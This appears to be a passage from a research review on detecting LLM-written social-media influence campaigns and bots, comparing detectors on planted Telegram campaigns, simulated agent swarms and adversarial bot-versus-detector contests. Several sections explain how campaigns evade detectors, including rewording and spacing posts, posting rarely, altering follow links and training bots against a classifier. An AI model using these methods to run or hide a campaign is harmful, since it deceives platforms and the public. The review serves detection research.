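| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
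| Copied text, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied text, over six hours | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
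| Each channel's own voice, over six hours, in wartime | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased vague claims, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| The same, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claims in each channel's own voice, over six hours, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Each of the first three detectors works only when a campaign leaves the one trace it checks for. The identical-text detector finds every campaign that copies its posts but none that rewords them. The shared-link detector is decisive when the posts contain a link and useless otherwise. The synchrony detector has an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when the channels post within five minutes of each other, but 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. Since a language model already rewords each post, an operator can avoid all three detectors with no extra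 work.

A simple explanation for the scores below 0.5 is that real channels occasionally publish the same text as each other, while reworded campaign channels don't. It doesn't require the detectors to have learned the wrong pattern. If every campaign channel scored zero and 18% of the real channels scored above zero, the AUC would be 0.41, counting a tie as half.

The synchrony detector also scores slightly below perfect on campaigns that post within five minutes, probably because its intervals are only two minutes long. Two posts made at random times within the same five minutes fall in the same interval only about a third of the time. Pacheco and colleagues used half-hour intervals on Twitter. Longer intervals catch looser coordination but also more coincidences, such as when many real channels post at once on a busy news day.

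The detector of similar wording held up better, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.98 on the reworded campaigns in the table. A paraphrase usually keeps the name of its subject, and most of the campaigns concerned invented organisations whose names appear nowhere else in the data. When the researchers used vague rumours instead, such as the opening of a new humanitarian corridor, the AUC for paraphrased posts spread over six hours fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

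The detector also does better when a campaign has more channels. For the same kind of paraphrased campaign, its AUC was 0.63 with five channels, 0.88 with ten and 0.95 with twenty. A channel's score counts only its five strongest links, and with more partners, it is more likely that some happened to word the message as that channel did.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that vague claims weaken this detector, but it still reached 0.92 on vague claims that each channel restated in its own voice four times a day. On the quietest campaign of that kind, it did as well as the detector that looks for similar meaning. One possible reason is that the rewriting failed in 3% to 6% of the posts that pushed the message, so the channel published the original text unchanged. A few exact copies could make a noticeable difference when a channel pushes the message only 14 times in two weeks.

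### How far to trust the perfect scores

The detector that looks for posts with similar meaning had an AUC of 1.00 on all 18 campaign versions that posted four times a day. Its precision among the top K, where K is the number of channels in the campaign, was at least 0.87. It found campaigns split between English and Russian as easily as those in one language. The result was consistent across the three versions of each campaign, so it doesn't depend on a particular set of texts.

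But the researchers' design may have made the campaigns easier to find than real ones. One language model wrote all the cover posts in response to the same headlines, so two campaign channels could have similar cover posts even if neither ever pushed the message. The researchers could have measured this effect by planting channels that published only cover posts, but they report no such control.

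The quiet campaigns limit how large the effect could have been. They had as many cover posts per day as the loud ones, so if the cover posts had strongly resembled each other, the quiet channels would also have ranked at the top. They did not, so most of the loud campaigns' visibility must have come from the posts that pushed the message.

The perfect scores also apply only to campaigns that spread each message over six hours or less. The detector compares posts up to six hours apart, so it could compare every campaign post with the others carrying the same message. The test doesn't measure how well the detector would do against campaigns that repeat a message over days. Raising the six-hour limit would let it compare more of those campaigns' posts, but would also produce more matches between real channels covering the same story.

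The invented channels were also new, with only two weeks of posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that real operations often use old accounts, combine several strategies and change them in response to detection. The age of the channels doesn't affect these five detectors, which compare only recent posts. The campaigns' fixed schedule is a more serious limitation, because it can't represent an operator who changes strategy when a platform removes some of the channels.

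### Why quiet campaigns disappear

At one campaign post a day, the detector of similar meaning ranked few campaign channels near the top, despite its high AUC. Precision among the ten highest-ranked channels was 0.10 for paraphrased posts and 0.03 for posts in each channel's own voice. Across the three versions of each campaign, campaign channels took three of the 30 top-ten places when posts were paraphrased and one when they were in each channel's own voice. With ten campaign channels among 205, a random ranking would put one or two in those 30 places on average.

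The AUC of 0.94 for paraphrased posts means that, on average, about 12 of the 195 real channels rank above a campaign channel. For posts written in each channel's own voice, the AUC is 0.87 and about 25 real channels rank above a campaign channel.

These real channels appear because their ordinary scores overlap with those of a quiet campaign. In a quiet campaign, each channel publishes 154 posts in two weeks, and 14 of them push the message. If each of the 14 matches its counterpart in another channel, the link between the two has a weight of 14/154, or 0.09, and five such links give a score of 0.45. In a week with no campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that real channels had a median score of 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44.

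A quiet campaign channel should therefore rank just inside the top tenth, with about 19 real channels above it, which is between the 12 and 25 that the two AUCs imply. This estimate is rough because the real channels' scores come from only one week and about half the channels in the test. The same comparison explains the perfect results for loud campaigns, whose expected score of 1.43 is over three times the level that a tenth of the real channels exceed.

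Comparing meanings more accurately would not help much, because the estimate of 0.45 already assumes that the detector matches every campaign post, and some real channels are still more similar to each other than that. Better results would require another kind of evidence, or a way to discount similarities that have an innocent explanation, such as two channels translating reports from the same news agency. The shuffling test that Pacheco and colleagues suggest would not do this on its own, because two channels that rely on the same agency are more alike than chance would make them.

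Detection depends as much on the background channels as on the campaign. The same detectors could no longer find even the loud campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model also wrote most of the other channels.

### Which real channels the detectors flag

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also checked which real channels each detector would wrongly flag. For each campaign, they set the threshold to catch eight of its ten channels. The detector that looks for similar meaning then flagged at most 0.3% of the real channels for loud campaigns. For the quietest campaign, in which each channel used its own voice, it flagged 16.6%, or about 32 of 195. Only about one in five flagged channels would then belong to the campaign.

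These false alarms were unevenly spread across political perspectives, which the researchers had assigned to the channels from their descriptions and sample posts:

| Perspective of the real channels | Wrongly flagged in the quietest campaign |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
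| Israeli | 0% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to how the channels get their material. Aggregators relay reports from the same agencies, and outlets close to a government repeat each other's reports, so both publish unusually similar posts. Some of these channels may also belong to a real campaign, in which case flagging them would be correct.

In the wartime test, the other text detector, which looks for similar wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%), compared with 56% of the aggregators and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab channels. With only eight Israeli channels, flagging one more or one fewer would change their rate by over 12 points. Still, the detector flagged five of them in this test, while none was flagged in the other. An audit of one detector in one period therefore can't establish which communities another detector would treat unfairly.

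A platform would also have trouble choosing the threshold. The researchers could set it to catch eight of ten campaign channels because they knew which channels belonged to the campaign. An analyst looking for an unknown campaign would have to guess, and a threshold low enough to catch a quiet campaign would flag dozens of real channels when there is no campaign.

### Using weak evidence about who wrote the posts

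None of these five detectors checks whether a language model wrote the posts. *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, by Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues at the University of Münster, proposed making artificial campaigns to test detectors, because platforms' restrictions on sharing data had left researchers without benchmarks.

In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) then asked whether a poor detector of machine-written messages could still reveal a campaign by processing a whole stream of them. They tried several standard classifiers and a siamese neural network, which learns to compare two inputs by processing both in the same way. They found that a poor detector could reveal a campaign if the campaign released a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

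A campaign is easier to detect when it posts more messages. Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine-written messages and 10% of human ones, and people post 1,000 messages about an election in an hour. The detector will flag about 100 of them by mistake, usually between 80 and 120. If a campaign adds 50 machine-written messages, the expected number of flags rises to 140, which is clearly above the usual range, although over two thirds of the flagged messages are still human. If the campaign adds only ten, the expected number rises to 108, which is within that range.

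Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, an article in the journal *PLOS ONE*, extends this idea to what it calls micro-campaigns. The study has three stages:

1. Grimme used GPT to write messages and embedded them in recorded streams of real ones.
2. He compared several detectors that judge one message at a time. The best was based on RoBERTa, the older language model that also appeared in the tests on BotSim-24.
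3. He combined the detector's verdicts by time, by user and by topic, and looked for concentrations.

This procedure found what the abstract calls clear patterns in the planted campaigns. The abstract reports no error rates or campaign sizes, so the result can't be compared numerically with the AUCs from Telegram. It also doesn't report how many human messages the detector flagged, which determines how large a campaign must be to stand out.

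Combining the verdicts in three ways should help with smaller campaigns. Eight extra flags would go unnoticed among the 100 false ones in the example above, but they would stand out if they all came from three accounts discussing the same rumour. The approach also doesn't need the posts to resemble each other, an advantage over the detectors that Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested.

A detector of machine-written text might work even on the quiet campaigns. A language model wrote the cover posts as well as the campaign posts, so the detector would have 154 machine-written posts to examine in each channel instead of 14. Antonakaki and Ioannidis note that the style of such posts may reveal a campaign, but they didn't run such a detector on the planted channels. It would presumably also flag an honest channel that uses a language model to translate or summarise the news.

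Combining verdicts by user does not correct errors about people who consistently write in a way that a detector mistakes for a machine's. Collecting more of their messages makes the mistake look more certain. This problem appeared in the fox8 study, where about a third of the human accounts had average scores above the cut-off.

### The claim about the 2024 election

Grimme also applied the procedure to messages from the 2024 US presidential election. The abstract reports increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. These findings are much harder to support than the result on planted campaigns, because nobody knows who or what wrote the election messages.

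A rise in flagged messages could have at least three causes. Campaigns may have posted more machine-written text. Ordinary people may have started using chatbots to write their posts, which would be a real increase in AI-generated content but no sign of a campaign. Or people's writing may have changed as the election approached, with more slogans and repeated headlines, causing the detector to make more mistakes. In the example above, the number of flags also rises from 100 to 140 if the detector wrongly flags 14% of human messages instead of 10%, even if no messages are machine-written.

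The planted campaigns can't distinguish between these causes, because they show that the procedure responds to machine-written messages when a researcher adds some, but not that it responds only to them. A useful check would be to run the same detector on tweets from the 2020 election, before ChatGPT existed. If flags also rose towards polling day that year, most of the 2024 rise could be due to a change in how people write. The abstract mentions no such comparison and no confirmation from a platform or an independent investigation, so the election result is best treated as a lead to follow up.

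*Synthetic Politics* (2025), which studied the same election, has a similar limitation. It looked for AI-generated political content on X with a version of RoBERTa trained on 8,000 election-related claims, some written by people and the rest by three open language models (Llama, Falcon and Mistral). A test on further claims of known origin can measure how well the detector recognises text from those three models, but not how often it misclassifies real election tweets, which may come from other models or from people who write nothing like the human examples. If both studies found an increase, their agreement would be only weak confirmation, because two detectors built on RoBERTa may well make the same mistakes.

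## Traces left by agents that organise themselves

Antonakaki and Ioannidis decided in advance what message each planted channel would push and when. An operator could instead give a swarm a goal and let the agents work out how to pursue it. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated such a swarm to see whether the agents would coordinate in the ways researchers have observed in real campaigns.

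### Ten campaign agents and forty bystanders

The simulated network is modelled on X and has 50 accounts, all run by the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten belong to the campaign and aim to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they know at the start. The other 40 are organic accounts with profiles based on real Twitter users who discussed the 2020 US election. Half of them share the campaign's political views and half oppose them.

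A run lasts 50 rounds. In each round, an agent sees up to 100 posts, half from accounts it follows and half chosen at random from the others. It can post, comment, re-share, like, follow or stay silent. Orlando and colleagues ran three versions of the campaign, three times each:

- **Shared goal:** the campaign agents know the goal but not who else is pursuing it.
- **Known teammates:** each agent also has a list of the other nine.
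- **Collective decisions:** the agents know their teammates and confer every five rounds. They review how their posts performed, and each makes three recommendations. A separate agent merges these into five ranked strategies for the whole group.

### What the campaign agents had in common

The first three measures in the table describe the network of comments and re-shares among the ten campaign agents. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Clustering measures how often two accounts with a common contact are linked to each other, and reciprocity is the share of links that run both ways. Post similarity is the cosine similarity of the posts' embeddings. Re-share similarity is the cosine similarity of two accounts' weighted lists of re-shared posts, much like the measure that Pacheco and colleagues used on the White Helmets data.

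| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions | Organic accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | not reported |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Similarity of re-shares | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Positive tone of comments | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.62 to 0.64 |

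A shared goal was enough to make the campaign agents behave alike, even when they did not know who their teammates were. Their posts were much more similar to each other than the organic accounts' posts were, and their re-shares overlapped about two and a half times as much. They also directed 82% of their re-shares at each other, compared with 18% if they had chosen evenly among all other accounts and 31% if they had chosen evenly among those that favoured the candidate.

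The hashtag probably helped the campaign agents find each other. At the start only they knew it, so any post containing it came from a teammate. An agent that re-shared such posts just to spread the hashtag would have supported its teammates without knowing who they were.

The hashtag also spread to the organic accounts. It appeared in 42% of original posts when the agents shared a goal, 47% when they knew their teammates and 54% when they made collective decisions. The 42% figure had a standard deviation of 19 points, so the rise to 47% could easily be chance. In Orlando and colleagues' adoption curves, organic accounts that shared the campaign's views adopted the hashtag faster when the agents knew their teammates, with or without collective decisions. Opponents adopted it fastest when the agents made collective decisions.

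Fast adoption of a hashtag helps the campaign but also makes it harder to detect through shared hashtags. Under the ln(N/m) weighting described in the previous section, a hashtag that 10 of 50 accounts use has a weight of 1.61. Once 40 accounts use it, its weight falls to 0.22, and most of the accounts it links are organic.

### How much knowing one's teammates adds

Orlando and colleagues mainly conclude that agents that merely know who their teammates are coordinate almost as well as agents that deliberate and agree on a strategy. If so, a platform can't count on finding a leader or a planning channel behind a coordinated group. The agents' stated reasons suggest how this works. Several said they re-shared a post because it came from a teammate or because teammates had already supported it.

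The conclusion fits the network measures best, but these could not differ much between the conditions. Ten agents form only 45 pairs, and when the agents knew their teammates, about 40 of those pairs had some contact during the 50 rounds. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that such a small group can hide differences between the conditions. Clustering adds little information, because a network with 89% of its pairs linked at random would also have a clustering of about 0.89.

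(The count of 40 pairs assumes that density ignores the direction of links, although the paper describes a directed network. With 90 possible one-way links, a density of 0.89 would leave only ten missing. At least 70 of the 80 existing links would then be returned, for a reciprocity of about 0.88 instead of the published 0.68.)

Knowing their teammates had a smaller effect on the similarity of agents' re-shares, which is closer to what coordination detectors use. It raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.31. Collective decisions raised it further to 0.35, so they accounted for more than half of the total increase.

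It is also unclear whether the names alone made the difference. The main text states that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but an appendix describes the prompt for known teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents may have cooperated more because of these instructions. The version with collective decisions uses the same prompt, so comparing it with known teammates is still a fair test of what deliberation adds. To learn what the names add, researchers would have to supply them without the instructions.

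### Could a detector use these differences?

Orlando and colleagues compared averages and didn't run a detector or set a threshold for flagging accounts. A large difference between averages doesn't guarantee good detection. Suppose the similarity of re-shares follows a bell curve around 0.28 for pairs of campaign agents and around 0.11 for pairs of organic accounts. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05, a random campaign pair is more similar than a random organic pair 99% of the time, but this falls to 73% if the standard deviation is 0.2. The published standard deviations describe variation in the averages, not among individual pairs, so they can't be used to tell which case is closer.

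The organic accounts are also an easy comparison, because 400 of their 780 pairs join a supporter of the campaign's views to an opponent. If the organic averages cover all pairs, they are low partly because supporters and opponents write about politics differently and re-share different posts. A harder test would compare the ten campaign agents with ten organic supporters of the same candidate. That test matters most for density, clustering and reciprocity, which have no organic comparison, because enthusiastic supporters might interact with each other just as much as the agents do.

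Three runs per condition are too few to establish small differences. With three runs against three, the usual rank test can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.1, however clear the result. Orlando and colleagues therefore don't claim significance for the network measures. They report p-values below 0.001 for the similarity of posts and re-shares, but this treats every pair as a separate observation. Pairs from the same run share agents and feeds, so the evidence is weaker than those p-values imply. The gap between campaign agents and organic accounts is much more reliable because it is large and appears in all three conditions.

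The network's size could bias the results in either direction. In a network of 50 accounts where each agent sees up to 100 posts a round, campaign agents will almost certainly see each other's posts. Ten agents on a platform of millions might never do so unless they knew whom to look for. A shared goal would then leave fewer traces than it did here, and knowing one's teammates would make a bigger difference. The study also covers only one model and one hashtag. It measures whether agents re-share the same posts but not how close together in time, although the abstract describes their amplification as "more synchronized".

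Outside the laboratory, signs of coordination among language-model agents seem to be common even where nobody has identified a campaign. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a site for AI agents, for four signs that one operator ran several of them: duplicate posts, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differ only by a number, and replies to one's own posts. It found at least one sign in 3,734 agents (13.7%). Some of the signs are weak evidence, since an agent can reply to itself without any partners. A detector that relied on any one of these signs would flag all 3,734 agents, and nobody knows how many of them work together.

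### Working together while staying hidden

The findings from the planted Telegram campaigns and the self-organised swarm seem to conflict. Antonakaki and Ioannidis removed most traces by design, and Bu and colleagues trained bots to form human-like links. But the agents that Orlando and colleagues left to organise themselves repeated each other's message and re-shared each other's posts.

The difference makes sense if cooperation brings a benefit that is hard to get without leaving traces. Organic accounts re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times when the agents shared a goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they made decisions collectively. The agents' own re-shares became more similar in the same order. An operator who told the agents to stop supporting each other would remove a trace but might also lose some of the audience.

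Neither experiment can measure this trade-off. The simulation as described has no moderators and no penalty for being caught, so the self-organised agents had no reason to hide. They agreed on strategies for gaining attention and keeping the message consistent, and they might have cooperated less openly if the platform had been removing accounts. In the other experiment, the recorded channels couldn't respond to the planted campaigns, so we don't know whether a campaign quiet enough to stay hidden would have persuaded anyone.

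*When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, which came out a few months before the study by Orlando and colleagues, measured both harm and detection. It placed 100 malicious agents among 900 benign ones and ran each experiment ten times. In one version a leader assigned tasks, and in the other the agents could recognise their partners' posts and decided for themselves whether to support them. The leaderless group spread more misinformation, which the researchers attribute to its more varied behaviour. Varied behaviour should also be harder for a coordination detector to spot, so the leaderless group may have been better hidden as well.

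The main results don't test that possibility, because they don't give separate detection rates for the two kinds of group. The detector, GPT-4, judged each agent by its own actions and was 91% to 95% accurate. Calling every account benign would have been 90% accurate at the start. The researchers also found that malicious agents tended to cluster together, but this clustering used the agents' private notes on their own strategy, which a platform couldn't read.

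In the same simulation, the malicious group gained more engagement as it grew from one account to 100, with total activity held constant. Spreading activity this way may help an operator evade an account classifier, because each account contains less evidence. But it may also make the group easier for a coordination detector to find, because there are more matching accounts, which helped the detector of similar wording in the Telegram tests.

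*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a much larger campaign, with 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 simulated civilians. A hidden manager guides the agents through ten phases, so they organise themselves less freely than those in the smaller study. On a scale from 0 to 10, the civilians' average opinions moved in the intended direction by 0.13 points on each of two topics and by 0.34 on a third, compared with matched runs without a campaign.

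The results also include a "coordinated posting score", but it was exactly 1.000 in every campaign run, so it can't be used to test whether closer coordination brings more influence. Olejnik and colleagues don't define the score in the main text or give the civilians' score for comparison, and they ran no detector.

Cooperation can even help attackers hide, depending on what the detector examines. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) simulated phishing in an email network. Attackers who controlled several accounts evaded detection more often than those with only one. They did best when the other accounts sent messages supporting the main email, perhaps because the support made it look like part of a normal conversation. A detector that compared the senders with each other might instead treat the supporting messages as evidence of coordination.

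Data from real campaigns can't easily show whether a campaign has to give up influence to stay hidden. Di Marco and colleagues estimated how far messages would spread from the accounts in several state-backed campaigns, and found that some campaigns were as well placed to spread messages as the most central accounts in their networks. But a platform had already caught all of the campaign accounts, so the data don't cover campaigns that stayed hidden.

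*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, lets bots weigh influence against the risk of detection. An operator might therefore not have to find the right balance by hand. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still listed a comparison of centrally coordinated accounts, adaptive groups of agents and mixed human-AI campaigns as work for future simulations. The comparison is meant to show when such campaigns become influential. To measure how much influence a campaign gives up by hiding, researchers would also have to run the same detectors on each kind of campaign and vary how severely the platform punishes the accounts it catches.

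## How attackers and detectors adapt to each other

A bot operator who keeps losing accounts will probably change how the remaining ones behave, and a platform that misses the changed accounts can retrain its detector on them. Experiments differ mainly in whether the detector also adapts. In a one-sided test, researchers change the bots but not the detector. In a two-sided test, they also retrain the detector on the changed bots, sometimes over several rounds. Bots that defeat a detector in a one-sided test can do much worse after researchers retrain it.

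### Changing the bots and leaving the detector alone

In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) ran a one-sided test on the real bot accounts in TwiBot-20. They had language models alter the text of each bot's posts, the list of accounts it followed, or both, but left follower counts and creation dates alone because a language model can't easily change those. They then used the altered accounts to test detectors trained on unaltered ones.

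Some of the detectors were also language models. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts, gave each copy a different combination of metadata, posts and follow links, and combined their predictions by vote. On unaltered accounts, this ensemble had an F1 of 0.915 on TwiBot-20 and 0.792 on TwiBot-22, while the best older detectors reached 0.891 and 0.726. The ensemble needed fine-tuning to do this well on TwiBot-20, where a ChatGPT ensemble given only a few labelled examples was 63.2% accurate, compared with 89.9% after fine-tuning.

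The table gives each detector's lowest accuracy on TwiBot-20 under each kind of change. BotPercent is an older detector that combines several kinds of data.

| Detector | Unaltered bots | Altered text | Altered links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotPercent | 75.5% | 64.9% | no effect | 64.9% |
| BotRGCN | 73.7% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, posts and metadata | 86.2% | 83.5% | no effect | 83.5% |
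| Fine-tuned ChatGPT, ensemble | 89.9% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 85.0% |

Altering the bots' text lowered BotRGCN's accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while altering their links lowered it by up to 14. When both were altered, BotRGCN did little better than the roughly 56% it would have scored by always choosing the larger class. The paper's headline loss of up to 29.6% is the relative fall in BotRGCN's F1 score, from 0.766 to 0.539, when only the links were altered. Qian, Zhao and Niu had earlier found that a network classifier remained stable against altered bots, but they had altered only the text.

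BotPercent's starting figure of 75.5% is doubtful. In the paper's main comparison on TwiBot-20, BotPercent scores 84.5%, while 75.5% and the F1 shown here for BotPercent are RoBERTa's scores. If 84.5% is correct, BotPercent lost about 20 points instead of 11.

The ChatGPT ensemble lost at most 4.9 points. Some of that stability may come from the metadata, which the attack did not change. The ensemble lost slightly more when another model, LLaMA2-70B, had altered the accounts than when ChatGPT had, perhaps because a model can detect some patterns in its own output. In one case, the accuracy of a ChatGPT detector that uses follow links rose from 88.4% to 90.5% after the changes.

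In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) report more damaging attacks on language-model detectors that cut accuracy by up to 48%. They also report a defence that combines several models and stays about 86% accurate.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether the altered posts kept their original content, since a harmless post would be no use to a campaign. GPT-4 compared the old and new versions on a four-point scale and rated the content as generally preserved. The gap between the ChatGPT detectors' stated confidence and their accuracy was already about 0.2, and the changes widened it by 28.4% on average. This is a problem for a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators.

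### Why a fixed detector exaggerates the attacker's gain

A test in which only the bots adapt measures how far they have moved from what the detector learned. They may still be easy to tell from people in some other way.

Suppose a detector scores every account on how formulaic its posts are. Humans' scores follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Bots' scores follow the same curve around 3, and the detector flags every account that scores above 1.5. The bots' operator then changes their average score, and the platform retrains the detector by choosing the best new cut-off for equal numbers of bots and humans.

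| Bots' average score | Bots caught by the old cut-off | Bots caught after retraining | Humans flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no change) | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| −3 | almost none | 93% | 7% |

In the last row, the operator has overcorrected, and the bots' posts are now less formulaic than people's. The old detector is useless, but one retrained to flag low scores works as well as the original did. When the bots' average score is 1, the operator's gain survives retraining, because the retrained detector catches 69% of the bots only by flagging nearly a third of humans. Yet the old detector does better in that case than in the last row. A test in which only the bots adapt can therefore show a large drop in detection even when retraining would catch the bots easily.

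The same caution applies to the losses that Bu and colleagues report for their bots with human-like links.

### Letting both sides learn

*Adversarial Botometer* (Najari, Rafiei and colleagues, 2024) sets up the contest between bots and detectors as a game. A small neural network writes replies as a bot, a second one tries to tell them from human tweets, and each trains on the result. The detector reads only text and isn't Botometer, despite the paper's title. The data include Cresci-2017, with 39,264 tweets by people and 5,172 by bots that promoted a politician, mobile apps or Amazon products.

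The outcome is hard to judge because Najari and colleagues report training curves but no error rates for successive versions of the detector. They conclude that the bot can outpace the detector because the bot's training loss falls faster. But the two losses measure success at different tasks, so comparing them can't establish which is winning. They also take the bot's rising reward as a sign that the detector is improving, although the bot earns that reward by fooling the detector.

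Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, provide much better evidence. Their bot, EvoBot, is a version of Llama 2, a small open language model, that first learned to imitate human tweets. They used 12 communities from TwiBot-22, with about 40,000 accounts, 13% of them bots. The detector resembles BotRGCN and reads metadata, tweets and follow links. The contest has four rounds, each with two parts:

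- EvoBot writes new tweets for the bot accounts, and trains on the detector's verdicts about them. The accounts' profiles and links don't change.
- A new classifier trains on accounts with EvoBot's tweets and joins the detector, which averages the classifiers from every round so far.

Each new classifier trains on tweets from the previous version of EvoBot, so it is always one version behind, as a platform's detector would be. Its F1 score against the current version fell from 0.851 before the first round to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550. Kong and colleagues take the levelling-off as a sign that the contest was stabilizing, but a single round with little change is weak evidence for that.

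These scores suggest that the bot was winning, but the starting point is misleading. The first EvoBot was much easier to detect than the real bots whose tweets it replaced. Other results in the same paper allow a fairer comparison:

| Detector | F1 on the original bots | F1 on the final EvoBot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | 0.424 | 0.393 |
| After four rounds | 0.561 | 0.550 |

The final EvoBot was only slightly harder to catch than the original bots, and retraining the detector made both easier to catch. Testing only with a fixed detector would have given an F1 of 0.393 and missed the recovery to 0.550 after retraining.

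(Kong and colleagues describe humans as the positive class, but these scores must be for bots. The fixed detector was 80.5% accurate on the final EvoBot. With so few bots in the data, its F1 for humans would have to be above 0.8.)

Some of the recovery may come from averaging rather than from EvoBot. The retrained detector averages five classifiers, which usually helps even if all five learn from the same data. The newest classifier alone had an F1 of 0.457 on the original bots, not much above the 0.424 from before the contest. Kong and colleagues credit the variety of bots from different rounds. To test that, they would need to compare their detector with an average of five classifiers trained only on the original accounts.

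An F1 of 0.55 is still low. In a separate test on single tweets, the final detector correctly identified 35.3% of EvoBot's tweets as bot-written and wrongly flagged 13% of human tweets. Five human judges correctly identified 38.0% of EvoBot's tweets and wrongly flagged 27% of the human ones.

### Whether retraining helps against other bots

Researchers usually test a retrained detector on bots from the same source as its training bots. The two sets share an operator and often a language model, topics and profile style. The test therefore measures how well the detector would find the rest of a campaign that a platform has already partly uncovered, but the next campaign may share none of these features. *TRACE-Bot* reports high accuracies from tests of this kind.

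Kong and colleagues did try their detector on two outside collections of real Twitter accounts:

| Dataset | F1 before the contest | F1 after four rounds | Accuracy after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 0.148 | 0.285 | 43.7% |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.237 | 0.343 | 52.5% |

Training against EvoBot improved the detector on both datasets, but not enough to make it useful. On TwiBot-20, the detector was less accurate than always choosing the larger class.

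Kong and colleagues also repeated the contest with Llama 3 and saw a similar pattern. But the Llama 3 bot faced a detector that had trained against it, so we don't know how well a detector trained on Llama 2's tweets would recognise Llama 3's. The closest evidence is the detector's performance on tweets by the ordinary Llama 2, which had not been trained to imitate people or evade a detector. It recognised 48.2% of these tweets, compared with 35.3% of EvoBot's, but still missed more than half.

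*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* reports on retraining with a real audience. The researchers recruited 225 people, 86 of whom were active, to use an experimental social network for five days alongside 80 bots that promoted views on four subjects. The bots had learned by trial and error in simulation to spread their message while avoiding suspension by a detector. The paper doesn't describe them as language-model agents.

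The researchers first tested detectors that had never seen these campaigns, then trained them on some of the accounts and tested them on the rest:

| Detector | F1 without the campaigns' data | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RFS, a random forest that reads behaviour and metadata | 0.559 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a language model | 0.484 | 0.749 |
| BotBuster, which reads behaviour and metadata | 0.582 | 0.606 |

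Two of the three detectors improved a great deal, but the final scores are less impressive than they look, because one version of RFS had an F1 of 0.678 when it flagged every account. Its score was that high because just over half of the accounts in the test were bots. The retrained RFS scored 0.045 higher than that, the language model scored 0.071 higher, and BotBuster scored lower. The training and test data included accounts from the same four campaigns, so the gains would probably be smaller against a new campaign. The bots also had no chance to adapt to the retrained detectors.

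A detector trained on one kind of bot can fail on another, even when both are from the same period. Najari and colleagues trained text classifiers on one kind of Cresci-2017 bot, tested them on another, and concluded that such classifiers may not work well across domains. They also tried four classifiers, which had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.97 on Cresci-2017 but only 0.52 to 0.70 on tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections.

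*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) uses a more demanding design, training its detector on 13 datasets and testing it on two collected later. The detector therefore can't succeed just by recognising its training sources. The paper reports that the method generalises better than earlier detectors. None of the retraining studies above runs the equivalent test for simulated swarms, which would be to train a detector on EvoBot's accounts and test it on BotSim's or OASIS's.

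### What a disguise costs the operator

An operator has to weigh the benefit of each disguise against what the campaign loses by adopting it. Rewording and staggering posts didn't reduce the volume of the planted Telegram campaigns, but the quiet campaigns that nearly disappeared among real channels pushed their message only a quarter as often as the loud ones. Changing which accounts the bots follow may also weaken a campaign. In Feng and colleagues' test, removing follows reduced detection accuracy by 5.0% on average, compared with 2.5% for adding them. But a bot that unfollows its partners no longer sees their posts, which makes it harder for the group to support each other. The test couldn't measure that loss because it used recorded accounts, which couldn't react.

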